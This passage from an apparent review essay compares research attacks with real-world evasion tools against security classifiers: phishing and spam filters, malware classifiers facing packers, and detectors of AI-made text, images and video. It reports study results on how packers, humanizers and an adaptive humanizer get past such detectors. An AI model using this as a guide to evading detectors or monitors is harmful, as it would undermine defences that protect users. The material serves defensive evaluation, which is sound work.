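The detector gave uncertain results on the other 4,500 or so pages because they were unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo. In this sample, unfamiliar material caused far more uncertainty than suspected evasion did. A developer with this detector would probably have gained more from adding newer pages to the training data than from a defence against gradient attacks.

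The sample, however, contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. It leaves out pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which would include any very good attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that, short of asking the attacker, they could not prove how a given page was made.

Their study of Facebook's spam defences shows another difference between research tests and practice. Facebook has four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth layer, the one researchers usually attack, classifies the content of a post. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked them. The content classifier mostly receives what the other three layers let through, so its detection rate alone is a poor measure of how much spam reaches users.

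### What papers assume about the attacker

The same researchers also recorded what was tested in each of 88 papers, chosen from 1,549 at the leading security conferences. Of the 88, 63% used images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Some 89% studied only deep learning, although many companies use simpler models, and 20% ran experiments on a real system. Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 talk that only three papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and that none measured human effort.

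The human effort an attack takes can matter more than the number of times it queries the classifier, which is the measure papers prefer. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries, just over half the 608 used by the third-placed team. But the winners were two specialists who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while one person completed the third-placed entry by day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, most of them probably automated and requiring little work. For a seller of attack tools, weeks of expert labour would probably matter more than the number of queries.

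*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, of whom 201 answered every question. Only 4.1% described a system whose model and inputs were both open to outsiders, the access needed for research attacks that use the model's own gradients. For attacks that don't require seeing inside the model, the figure was 34.6%.

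Grosse and colleagues also compared respondents' query limits with the number of queries needed by 11 published attacks that work without access to the model's internals. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, a similar share set no limit, and 36.5% allowed no queries. They conclude that papers are often too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than it looks because an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, which covers about another quarter of respondents.

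The survey covered all kinds of AI systems, and only 13.7% of respondents worked at cybersecurity companies, so these percentages may not hold for safety classifiers. They don't hold for the publicly available monitors that Young tested, since anyone can download those and compute gradients. The percentages also don't show what attackers do with their access. An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than other security incidents.

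Research attacks can also be less effective in use than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. Such attacks worked less well in its own tests on live cloud services, which the paper attributes to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

An attack labelled "real-world" may not have involved a malicious attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known cases of attacks on machine learning, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and many of them had no malicious attacker. In some, academics had attacked a working product to show that they could, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

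Evaluation mistakes are common across research on machine learning in security, including work that isn't about evasion. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security venues over the previous decade for ten common pitfalls, such as unrepresentative samples and tests run only in the laboratory. Every paper had at least three, and several of the pitfalls affected most of the papers. Such errors tend to make results look too good. When a classifier does worse in use than its published score, a faulty test may therefore explain part of the drop, along with any difference between researchers' attacks and criminals' tools.

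### Why many researchers still test the worst case

Critics of gradient-based tests often overstate this evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such a system. It also gives good reasons why an attacker would struggle to do so, since outsiders can't see the model and the systems are not built to answer their queries. But in the 2023 talk, the answer to "Do real attackers compute gradients?" was "We cannot prove it (yet)." An attack that succeeds without anyone noticing leaves no record to search, and records of chatbot misuse have the same gap.

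Defenders of worst-case tests add that a record can only contain attacks that already exist. Athalye and colleagues (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence must also withstand future attacks. They defeated seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, exposing weaknesses that no archive of spam or phishing would have revealed. Several of the seven had seemed strong only because they made the usual gradient methods fail.

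A related reply is that gradient attacks let testers find much the same weaknesses as real attackers would, with less computing, even if real attackers don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) bases this argument on the assumption that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search but choose changes at random. That assumption is reasonable for someone who alters a file little by little, but it fits a phishing kit or a bulk mailer badly because these create new material.

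The simplicity of current attacks is also a poor guide to the future, because it shows only what was enough to beat the defences of the time. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort. If so, blurred logos are common because detectors still struggle with them, and a detector that handled every easy trick would give attackers a reason to put more work into better ones.

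Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on attacks against machine learning, replied in the online discussion where Sophos's Konstantin Berlin described the economics of cybercrime. Biggio agreed that the usual mathematical limits on changes were not very useful for malware, but thought an automated search over realistic changes could still find blind spots. He said the aim was to show that some designs, such as classifiers that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and had never been to get past a complete antivirus product. Berlin bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours.

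Apruzzese and colleagues thought both men had a point, because they had different attackers in mind. Berlin was worried about bulk attacks, which defenders soon notice, while many research papers assume an attacker who strikes rarely and quietly. Purchased tools are mostly used for bulk attacks, and for them the records are the better guide to which attacks a test should include. Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from such evidence. Their example is a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to handle the deliberate misspellings of telltale words they had seen spammers use, though it could still fail in the worst case.

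## Malware classifiers tested with off-the-shelf packers

Packers allow a more direct test of commercial tools than old spam does, because a researcher can buy a packer, run it on thousands of programs already known to be harmless or malicious, and see how a classifier's results change.

Many malware classifiers use static analysis, examining a file without running it. They look at features such as byte sequences, readable text and the list of system functions the program calls. Packing hides much of this, because a packed program's own instructions look much like random data until it runs. The stub, the short piece of code that unpacks them, remains visible.

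A packer adds a similar stub to every file, so a classifier can easily learn to treat the packer as a sign of malware. Such a classifier would wrongly flag harmless programs that are packed. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined about three years of files from an anti-malware company's customers. At least 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were up to half of the harmless ones. An earlier count of 3 million downloads, which the paper cites, found known packers in 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones, so flagging every file with a known packer would hardly beat guessing.

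Packing becomes a spurious sign of malware when most of the malware in a dataset is packed and most of the harmless software isn't. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) gives an early example with UPX, a very common packer. Packing the files lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on byte sequences from 98.7% to 95.0% on malware and from 92.1% to 74.8% on harmless files. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that the training data contained too few packed harmless programs.

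Researchers had seldom checked for this. Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on static malware classifiers and found that ten did not mention packing and ten used only unpacked programs. Another seven reported good results on both packed and unpacked files but did not discuss whether packing was equally common among their harmless and malicious files.

### One collected set and one packed in the laboratory

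Aghakhani and colleagues built two datasets. The first contains 50,724 Windows programs seen in circulation in 2017, from the anti-malware company and from EMBER, a public research dataset. The researchers ran the programs on isolated test systems to see which ones unpacked themselves. They kept 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones.

The second set contains about 290,000 files, made by running nine commercial and free packers on all these programs. The programs inside are the same, so this comes close to changing only the tool. However, the malicious programs were already packed when collected, so their laboratory versions were packed twice.

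The main classifier was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each file. The table gives its results with different training and test files.

| Training files | Test files | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected: packed malware and unpacked harmless files | More of the same | 96% | 3% |
| Collected: packed malware and unpacked harmless files | Collected packed harmless files | none included | 23% |
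| One packer | The same packer | 91–97% | 4–10% |
| Eight packers | The ninth packer | 95–98% | 5–83% |
| Nine packers | The same nine packers, plus unpacked harmless files | 89% | 12% |
| Nine packers | Collected packed files | 58% | 7% |
| Collected files | Nine packers, one at a time | 98–100% | 43–100% |

The researchers also tested what happens when harmless and malicious files use different packers. They trained the classifier on harmless files packed with four of the packers and malicious files packed with the other five, then swapped the packers for the test. Its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers, compared with 50% for guessing. It had learned to classify almost every file by its packer. This shortcut is very easy to learn, since another classifier, trained only to name the packer, was right more than 99.9% of the time.

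When harmless and malicious files shared a packer, the classifier could no longer use this shortcut, but it still did well. Commercial packers leave more of a program readable than many researchers had assumed, including parts of its headers, embedded resources such as version information, and sometimes part of its list of system functions. These remnants helped the classifier separate the two groups, though they don't necessarily reflect what the programs do. For example, one header field gives the size of the program's initial data, which tended to be larger for malware than for harmless software with some packers and smaller with others.

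When a packer was missing from training, the classifier missed few malicious programs packed with it but sometimes flagged many harmless ones. The false positive rate was below 18% for six of the nine packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. The researchers traced these high rates to harmless files that lacked the features the classifier used as signs of harmlessness. Some programs contain archives in Microsoft's CAB format, and most packers leave the archive's header readable. In the collected set, 39% of harmless programs had such headers but only 4% of malicious ones did, so the classifier weighted them heavily as evidence of harmlessness. Two of the three packers worked on few programs with CAB archives, and the third removed version information that the classifier also relied on.

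Commercial packers were not inherently harder to handle. When packers were left out of training, the false positive rate averaged about 20% for the four that the paper names as commercial and 30% for the other five. These rates are probably somewhat too low for all nine, because the researchers packed each program with several packers, and the same program could appear in both training and test files.

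MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, was only 52% to 61% accurate on packers left out of its training. It missed 83% of the malware packed with one of them and 6% with another. Although MalConv had far less training data here than its designers had used, its results suggest that an unfamiliar packer can cause missed malware as well as false alarms.

Detection fell most on malware collected in the wild. Random forests trained on the nine packers caught 89% of the malware that the researchers had packed themselves, but only 58% of the packed malware they had collected. The false positive rate also fell, from 12% to 7%, so a lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed malware. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware authors often prefer customised packers to off-the-shelf ones. Tools that look for known packers identified one in only 23% of the malicious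 files, although all of those files were packed. A test with nine popular packers therefore gave little evidence of how the classifiers would handle most of the packing in circulation.

### Two attacks of the researchers' own

Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote their own packer, which encrypts the whole program and leaves almost nothing else for a classifier to examine. A classifier trained and tested on its output was right 73% of the time, mostly because the harmless programs happened to be larger. When the researchers excluded file size and randomness and selected again from the remaining features, accuracy fell to 50%. Comparable accuracy for the nine existing packers was 92% to 97%.

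In another experiment, the researchers took malicious files that a classifier had caught and altered them to mislead it. Of the 2,494 files, 2,483 got past it. The same classifier caught about 95% of malware that had only been packed, so its failure against the adaptive attack was a poor guide to how it handled familiar packers.

### Six anti-malware products

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues tested six commercial products through VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. They chose products that VirusTotal or the products' makers described as using machine learning and static analysis alone. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files.

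The products flagged 67% to 92% of the harmless files and 66% to 91% of the malicious ones, depending on the product and packer. For every combination of product and packer, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other, so the verdicts were almost useless for telling whether a packed file was malicious. Testing only malware would have hidden this problem, because a product that caught 91% of it would have seemed to work well.

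VirusTotal discourages people from using its service to compare products, and an installed product may have other evidence to use. The test is also nearly eight years old, so current products could do much better. But verdicts from that period may still affect newer classifiers, because researchers often use VirusTotal to label their training data. If antivirus engines flag a harmless packed program, a researcher may label it as malware, and classifiers trained on that data then learn the same mistake.

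### A large study that found no effect

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They took 67,000 malicious programs from VirusTotal's commercial feed, 100 from each of 670 malware families (groups of related programs, such as versions of the same virus). For harmless software, they installed a large public collection of Windows packages and kept 16,611 program files. They then trained a random forest on much the same kinds of static features as Aghakhani and colleagues had used.

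The researchers identified 119 known packers, in 22% of the malicious files. The share of a malware family's files that were packed had almost no linear correlation with the classifier's accuracy on that family. The correlation was 0.015, on a scale from −1 to 1, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). If packing hid malware from the classifier, families with more packed files should have been harder to detect.

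The classifier seems to have handled packed files by relying more on byte sequences, which accounted for 62% of its measured feature importance on those files, compared with 49% on unpacked ones. The share for sequences of program instructions fell from 23% on unpacked files to 8% on packed ones. Dambra and colleagues suggest that the byte sequences worked like signatures, taken from parts of the file that packers leave unchanged or encrypt only weakly.

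The study is good evidence that popular packers do little to hide malware from a classifier trained on similar files. UPX alone appeared in 14% of the malicious samples, and the researchers split each family's files at random between training and testing, so the classifier had many chances to learn the common packers. They did not leave one packer at a time out of training to test how the classifier handled packers it had not seen.

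A correlation across families can also miss a modest effect. If packing lowered the detection rate by five percentage points, the rate for a family with 20% of its files packed would fall by only one point. That would be hard to see among the other differences between families, since the classifier caught only 40% of one virus family in which 6% of files were packed. The correlation also covers only malware, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier flagged benign packed software. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most of their random forest's errors on unfamiliar packers were false alarms of this kind.

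Dambra and colleagues call 22% a lower bound because their tools may miss custom packers, which they say might also explain why some families were hard to detect. The true figure could be much higher, because similar tools identified a packer in only 23% of Aghakhani and colleagues' malware, all of which was packed. Dambra and colleagues' tools may therefore have missed many packed files in families that appeared to have few.

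The same classifier's accuracy fell from about 0.96 to 0.82 on 18,000 files from 1,500 malware families absent from training, while a classifier that used the programs' behavior when run reached 0.90. Dambra and colleagues also trained a static classifier on fewer malicious files, spread unevenly across families. It matched the original's 0.96 accuracy on familiar families but reached only 0.65 on unseen ones. The scores on familiar malware did not reveal this difference between the two static classifiers. These results don't show how much of either drop was due to packers, because the new families also differed in their code.

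### What the classifiers rely on

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, studied which features lead a classifier to its verdict. They reused Aghakhani and colleagues' collected set and trained a neural network on six mixtures of 8,792 files. Each mixture was half packed malware and half harmless files, and the share of harmless files that were packed ranged from none to all across the mixtures. They then used TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate the classifier, and examined the tree's most important features in the files themselves.

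They judged that 85% to 90% of these features reflected packing, file metadata or text strings, and only 10% to 15% reflected malicious behaviour. When all the harmless files were unpacked, the most important feature was usually the text "QQSV", a by-product of how a common compiler translates certain instructions. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing had hidden it in malicious files.

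Adding packed harmless files mostly replaced one shortcut with another. The classifier now relied on traces of the digital certificates that software publishers use to sign their programs. These traces were much rarer in the malware. Certificates remained the main evidence even when every file in the mixture was packed. A second type of classifier relied on similar features, so the data probably caused the problem rather than the neural network.

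None of the mixtures contained unpacked malware. In nearly all the malicious files, packing had therefore hidden much of the code that would show what the program does, so a classifier mostly had to rely on other evidence. The percentages may not hold for a dataset that includes unpacked malware. The decision tree also only approximates the classifier, and people decided which features counted as behaviour.

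A certificate can be a legitimate feature for a classifier to use. If honest publishers sign their software more often than criminals do, a missing signature is weak evidence of malware. It becomes misleading when many honest programs are unsigned or criminals obtain valid signatures. Aghakhani and colleagues mention several well-known pieces of malware with valid signatures, including Stuxnet.

These findings help reconcile the two larger studies. A classifier can recognise packed malware from traces that have little to do with what the malware does, and its detection rate won't fall as long as new files contain the same traces. Files from a commercial packer seen in training usually do, which would explain why Dambra and colleagues found no effect. A packer that was missing from training may remove those traces or add others, so the classifier can miss malware or flag harmless programs,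 depending on which traces it relied on.

### Unseen packers in tests since 2025

Recent tests on unfamiliar packers mostly use classifiers that turn a file into an image, with each byte as a grey pixel. *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes conflicting findings about these classifiers. Some papers report accuracies of 95% to 99% on packed malware, while Kalapala and Zhang found nearly random results on unseen packers. The thesis also cites *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2024), which found that image-based detectors handled packing less well than other static methods did.

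Rietveldt trained a separate classifier for each of eleven packing methods and tested it on the others. The classifiers worked well across methods that preserved a file's structure but failed on those that changed its whole layout. This fits the idea that the remaining traces matter more than whether a packer is new. But it is limited evidence about commercial tools because six of the eleven methods were simple encryption or compression schemes, the programs were synthetic with harmful code removed, and the task was to name each program's type rather than decide whether it was harmful.

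Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025), in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, trained two image classifiers to tell packed files from unpacked ones, whether malicious or not. On familiar packers, the classifiers caught 95% and 94% of packed files, with false positive rates of about 2%. The researchers then packed 2,866 harmless programs with a slightly modified version of Lime Crypter, a tool popular with cybercriminals that was not in the training data. One classifier still recognised most of these files with high confidence, while the other was less certain and made more mistakes. The researchers call this robust generalisation but give no error rates for the test. The test also measured only whether the classifiers could recognise packing, which is common in legitimate software too.

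Detect It Easy, a program that identifies packers by known signatures, recognised every file from the original tool but none from the modified version. Dambra and colleagues had used the same program to help find packed files, which is another reason to think that their 22% is too low.

Alkhateeb and colleagues also describe packers that criminals rent as an online service, such as HeartCrypt. The operator can keep updating such a packer, so a classifier may soon encounter versions unlike those in its training data. The researchers' test used a single modified version of Lime Crypter, so it did not examine the effect of such updates.

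## Detectors of AI-made text, images and speech tested tool by tool

Researchers can test detectors on AI-made text, images and speech much as they do on packed programs. They can put an essay through a rewriting service or order a video from a commercial generator, so they know which product made each sample. Some have also run the same detectors on researchers' attacks or on fakes from freely available models, which comes closest to a direct comparison.

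### Student essays before and after rewriting

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) audited 19 rewriting tools, most of them humanizers. All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-made text, and their own detector did best in the study.

The researchers first sorted the tools by how well they wrote. The weakest tools inserted invented citations, strings of question marks or nonsensical sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared an original passage with a rewritten one and picked the more fluent. It preferred the rewritten passage 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst. The researchers limited their experiments to the best group, whose output a student might hand in. The eight tools in that group are five humanizers, the writing aids Grammarly and QuillBot, and DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that researchers published in 2023.

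The test texts were essays by school and university students, including many English learners, and AI-written essays with matching titles and lengths. Masrour and colleagues measured how many of the AI essays each detector caught before and after rewriting. They also ran the detectors on two researcher-made attacks from the public benchmark RAID, paraphrasing and synonym swapping. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

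| Detector | Plain AI essays | Humanized essays | RAID paraphrases | RAID synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| RADAR | 3.3% | 5.1% | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| Pangram's detector, no humanized text in training | 100% | 95.7% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Pangram's detector, some humanized text in training | 100% | 98.3% | 93.0% | 97.0% |

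Results on the research attacks were a good guide to performance on humanized text for GPTZero, a commercial detector, but not for Binoculars, a free detector from academic research. GPTZero caught more than twice as much humanized text as Binoculars, even though their averages across the two research attacks were nearly the same, at 62.5% and 61.9%.

The synonym attack predicted how Binoculars would do on humanized essays better than the paraphrase attack did. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to two language models, because AI-made text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Swapping in less common words probably makes a text less predictable, and Masrour and colleagues noticed that some of the 19 humanizing tools did little else. That could explain why Binoculars scored low on both the synonym attack and humanized essays, though nobody tested this.

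A serious weakness of this comparison is that the texts differ. RAID covers many kinds of writing by a range of AI models, while the humanized texts were all student essays. Results for RADAR, a detector trained in competition with a paraphrasing program, suggest how much this can matter. RADAR caught about 62% of the texts in each RAID attack but only 5% of the humanized essays. Humanizers can't explain the drop, because it caught only 3% of the plain AI essays. Masrour and colleagues attribute the result to RADAR giving so many human essays high scores that a 5% false positive rate required a very strict threshold. The difference in texts could also explain some of Binoculars' gap, but this is less likely because Binoculars caught 94.2% of the plain essays.

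The humanized set isn't purely commercial either, since it includes DIPPER. If all eight tools contributed equally, DIPPER's output could account for at most 12.5 percentage points of any rate in that column, far less than the 52-point gap between Binoculars' scores on paraphrases and on humanized essays.

Detection rates also depend on how many false alarms an operator will accept. At its stricter default threshold, GPTZero flagged only 1.5% of human essays, but its detection rate for humanized essays fell from 60.0% to 34.5%. Its rate for plain AI essays fell only from 99.7% to 95.6%. Plain AI text apparently scores so high that a stricter threshold hardly matters, while many humanized essays score between the two thresholds. An operator who tested only on plain AI text would not see how much the stricter threshold reduces detection of humanized essays.

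### What training on humanized text changed

Masrour and colleagues trained two versions of their detector, one without humanized text and one with a little. To get this text, they bought a basic one-month subscription to each humanizer and used it up. The resulting samples made up 0.68% of the training data, and the researchers trained the detector on them 18 times as often as on the others.

At the default threshold, the second version detected 97.5% of humanized essays, up from 73.1%, but its false positive rate also rose about twelvefold, from 0.27% to 3.4%. With both versions held to a 5% false positive rate, the detection rate rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Most of the 24-point gain at the default threshold was therefore available without the new data, by accepting more false positives. The new data still helped, cutting the number of missed essays by more than half at the same false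 positive rate.

The researchers also put human writing through the humanizers and kept the label "human" on the result, so that the detector would not treat traces of a humanizer as a sign of AI, much as a malware classifier should not treat a packer as a sign of malware. Without the rewritten human texts, the detector caught slightly fewer humanized essays (95.6%) and had about as many false positives. Adding the output of the weaker tools raised the detection rate to 98.9% but also raised the false positive rate to 6.0%.

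Masrour and colleagues say their detector copes with humanizers that were not in its training data. Their published rates pool the tools, so the best evidence comes from the detector's first version, which was trained on no humanized text and still caught 95.7% of the humanized essays at a 5% false positive rate. A new commercial tool therefore need not be a serious problem for a strong enough detector.

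They also built an adaptive attack by training their own humanizer on essays that existing tools had rewritten and the detector had missed. At the default threshold, the new humanizer's output was slightly harder to detect than that of existing tools, with 93.2% caught compared with 97.5%. At a 5% false positive rate it was slightly easier, with 100% caught compared with 98.3%. The attack was not very demanding, because it learned from the detector's past misses in a single round and never searched for new ones.

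### Tests by people who don't sell a detector

Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They declared no conflict of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. They put all the AI passages through one humanizer, StealthGPT, at its default setting. The table averages their results over six types of writing and four AI models, giving each combination equal weight.

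| Detector | Plain AI text missed | Humanized text missed | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Originality.ai | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 1.9% | 57% | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa (free, trained on output of the 2019 model GPT-2) | 16% | 50% | 58% |

GPTZero's losses were similar to those Pangram's staff had reported. It missed 26% to 77% of the humanized passages, depending on the type of writing and the AI model, compared with 65% of the humanized essays in *DAMAGE* at its default threshold. Pangram's detector also did as well as its makers had claimed. But StealthGPT was among the tools Masrour and colleagues used for training, so this probably did not test Pangram on a tool it had not been trained on.

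Originality.ai's low miss rates depend on the thresholds used. For each detector and type of writing, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that best separated human from plain AI text in their own collection. For Originality.ai on novels, that threshold was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a more ordinary threshold of 0.5, the same detector missed 37% of the plain text by Claude Opus 4, one of the AI models. A school or publisher would need a large set of texts of known authorship to find the better thresholds.

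The choice of threshold may have hurt GPTZero. For novels, blogs and résumés, its best threshold on plain text was 1.0, the highest possible score, and the researchers presumably kept it for humanized text. If so, GPTZero would miss any AI-written passage whose score fell even slightly after rewriting. The threshold can't fully explain the result, because GPTZero also missed about two-thirds of the humanized product reviews, where the threshold was 0.875.

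The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors against a researcher-made attack. It gave three newer AI models five passages by a well-known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, the models also wrote on the same topics from a short, plain prompt. The detectors missed at most 1% of the text written from the plain prompt. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%.

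In these rates, a verdict of "mixed" human and AI writing counts as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. The subject mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. All three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitated scientific writing, but no more than 5% of the fiction.

Epoch AI did not test any humanizer, but comparing its results with the Chicago study's suggests that no single attack is the hardest for every detector. Pangram missed more of Epoch AI's imitations (10%) than of the StealthGPT output in the Chicago study (1.3%), while GPTZero missed far more of the StealthGPT output (57%) than of the imitations (11%). The size of these differences means little because the two studies used different detector versions, AI models and subjects. But a developer who knew only GPTZero's results would have wrongly expected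 StealthGPT to be the bigger problem for Pangram too.

### Images from commercial generators

Unlike a humanizer, which alters a finished text, an image generator makes the whole picture. In *AdaptPrompt*, Jiang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested image detectors on ten GANs (an older type of generator), a set of freely available diffusion models (which build a picture by removing noise step by step), and three commercial products: Midjourney v5, Adobe Firefly and DALL-E 3.

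The main measure was average precision. To calculate it, one ranks all the images by the detector's score, with the most likely fakes first. At each fake, one notes what share of the images up to that point are fake. Average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random scores give about 50% when half the images are fake, as in these tests.

The researchers turned CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, into a detector in several ways. The table compares two of them. One adds a small trainable network and leaves CLIP unchanged, and the other retrains the entire part of CLIP that processes images. The fake images used for training came either from ProGAN, a 2018 GAN whose images have long been the standard training data in this field, or from the free diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5.

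| Source of training fakes | What the training changed | GANs | Free diffusion models | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Small added network | 99.6% | 96.8% | 70.3% |
| ProGAN | Whole image model | 99.3% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Small added network | 97.7% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Whole image model | 89.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

The detector in the first row would have looked excellent if tested only on research models, including diffusion models unlike anything in its training. On the commercial products, it was right only 55% of the time at the usual threshold, barely better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a regular pattern that ProGAN leaves in the fine detail of each image. A detector can learn that this pattern means "fake" and then classify any image without it as real.

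Training the first detector on newer images, which researchers made with a free model, raised its score on commercial products from 70.3% to 99.1%, presumably because free and commercial models leave similar traces. The older ProGAN images also worked with a different training method, which gave a score of 98.5% on commercial products (second row). The researchers don't explain why that method did so much better. The first two detectors scored within a percentage point of each other on GANs and free diffusion models, so a developer could not have told from those scores which would do worse on commercial products.

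It is harder to say why commercial products were so difficult for the first detector. The real photographs came from the same collection in the commercial and diffusion-model tests, so they don't explain the difference. But most of the diffusion images were only 256 pixels square, while the commercial ones came in various sizes. The detector also did somewhat worse, at about 92%, on Stable Diffusion and SDXL, the two free models with larger images. Size or image quality may therefore explain part of the drop, though 92% is still far above 70.3%. All three products date from 2023, and the results may not hold for their successors.

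A third ProGAN-trained detector had an average precision of 85.7% on the commercial products but classified only 59.6% of the images correctly. It probably ranked many of the fakes above the real photographs but still scored them below the threshold for calling an image fake. If so, a lower threshold would have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Training on the newer images also introduced weaknesses. On face swaps, which alter part of a real video frame, the average precision of the detector with the small added network fell from 91.4% to 66.2%. The researchers' best detector, also trained on Stable Diffusion images, correctly classified 96.5% of images without people but only 80.5% of images with them, in a small test of 400 images each. Heavy JPEG compression reduced its average precision to between 68% and 77%, with the largest drop on images from the commercial products. Social media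 sites routinely apply similar compression, so the 99.1% is not a reliable estimate of performance on images in circulation.

### Commercial video generators

Video is where the first section's example of a commercial gap came from. In *DF26*, two detectors had an AUC about 22 points lower on commercial generators than on open-source ones. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, ran 16 detectors on the same videos, and their results suggest that those two were not typical. (Yermakov also worked on *DF26*.)

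The table shows the AUC of six of these detectors, averaged separately over the four commercial generators and the three open-source ones. It includes only videos made from text prompts alone, which removes one of the differences between the two sets in the original comparison.

| Detector | Commercial generators | Open-source generators |
|---|---|---|
| TwinD | 0.948 | 0.966 |
| LTD-UFD | 0.845 | 0.944 |
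| VLAForge | 0.462 | 0.578 |
| GenD-PE | 0.756 | 0.709 |
| DDA | 0.925 | 0.645 |
| AlignedForensics | 0.896 | 0.542 |

LTD-UFD and VLAForge did worse on the commercial generators, by 10 and 12 points. DDA and AlignedForensics did better on them, by 28 and 35 points. Each detector seems to respond to traces that some generators leave and others don't. If commercial videos were harder to detect because they were better made, all the detectors should have done worse on them.

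Averages over three or four generators are also sensitive to which generators are chosen. AlignedForensics' AUC ranged from 0.393 to 0.746 across the three open-source generators, so a different set could have changed its average a good deal. The same is true of the original 22-point gap.

TwinD, the detector built by Yermakov and colleagues, had an AUC between 0.914 and 0.974 on each of the four commercial generators, none of which appeared in its training data. Like most face-forgery detectors, it was trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset made by pasting manipulated faces into real frames. The researchers added two kinds of fakes they made themselves, which they call twins because each starts from a real frame.

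To make the more important kind of twin, the researchers ran the frame through the autoencoder of an open-source video generator. An autoencoder compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and most recent generators use one as their last step. The rebuilt frame looks the same as the original but carries faint traces of the process. The researchers put the original pixels back in a random part of the frame so that the detector would learn to find traces that cover only some of it. To make the other kind, they blended an altered copy of a frame into the original, which imitates the seams of a face swap.

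The added fakes accounted for most of the difference. When trained on FaceForensics++ alone, the same model had an AUC of 0.629 on *DF26*. Adding the twins and some more real footage to the training data raised it to 0.952. As with the image detectors, training on fakes that researchers made with open-source software helped a detector recognize fakes from commercial products it had never seen. The commercial generators' autoencoders are not public, so nobody outside the companies knows how closely they resemble the one used in training.

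How well this works varies from product to product. Building the twins with a different open-source autoencoder raised the AUC by 8 points on one commercial video generator and lowered it by 9 on another. In a separate dataset that includes still images, TwinD's AUC was above 0.94 on several commercial image generators but only 0.64 and 0.68 on two others. An older detector, B-Free, scored about 0.95 on the generator where TwinD scored 0.64, so that generator's images can be detected.

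TwinD also did far worse on a simple scripted edit than on commercial generators. Adding faint random noise to the frames lowered its AUC on *DF26* from 0.958 to 0.558. The researchers had not included noise in the training, and they list this as a limitation.

### Commercial and free voice generators

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, compared how well people and a machine detector recognized fake speech from 138 systems. In an online game, 1,768 people listened to clips and judged whether each was real. The researchers grouped the systems by design and put commercial services such as ElevenLabs in a separate group.

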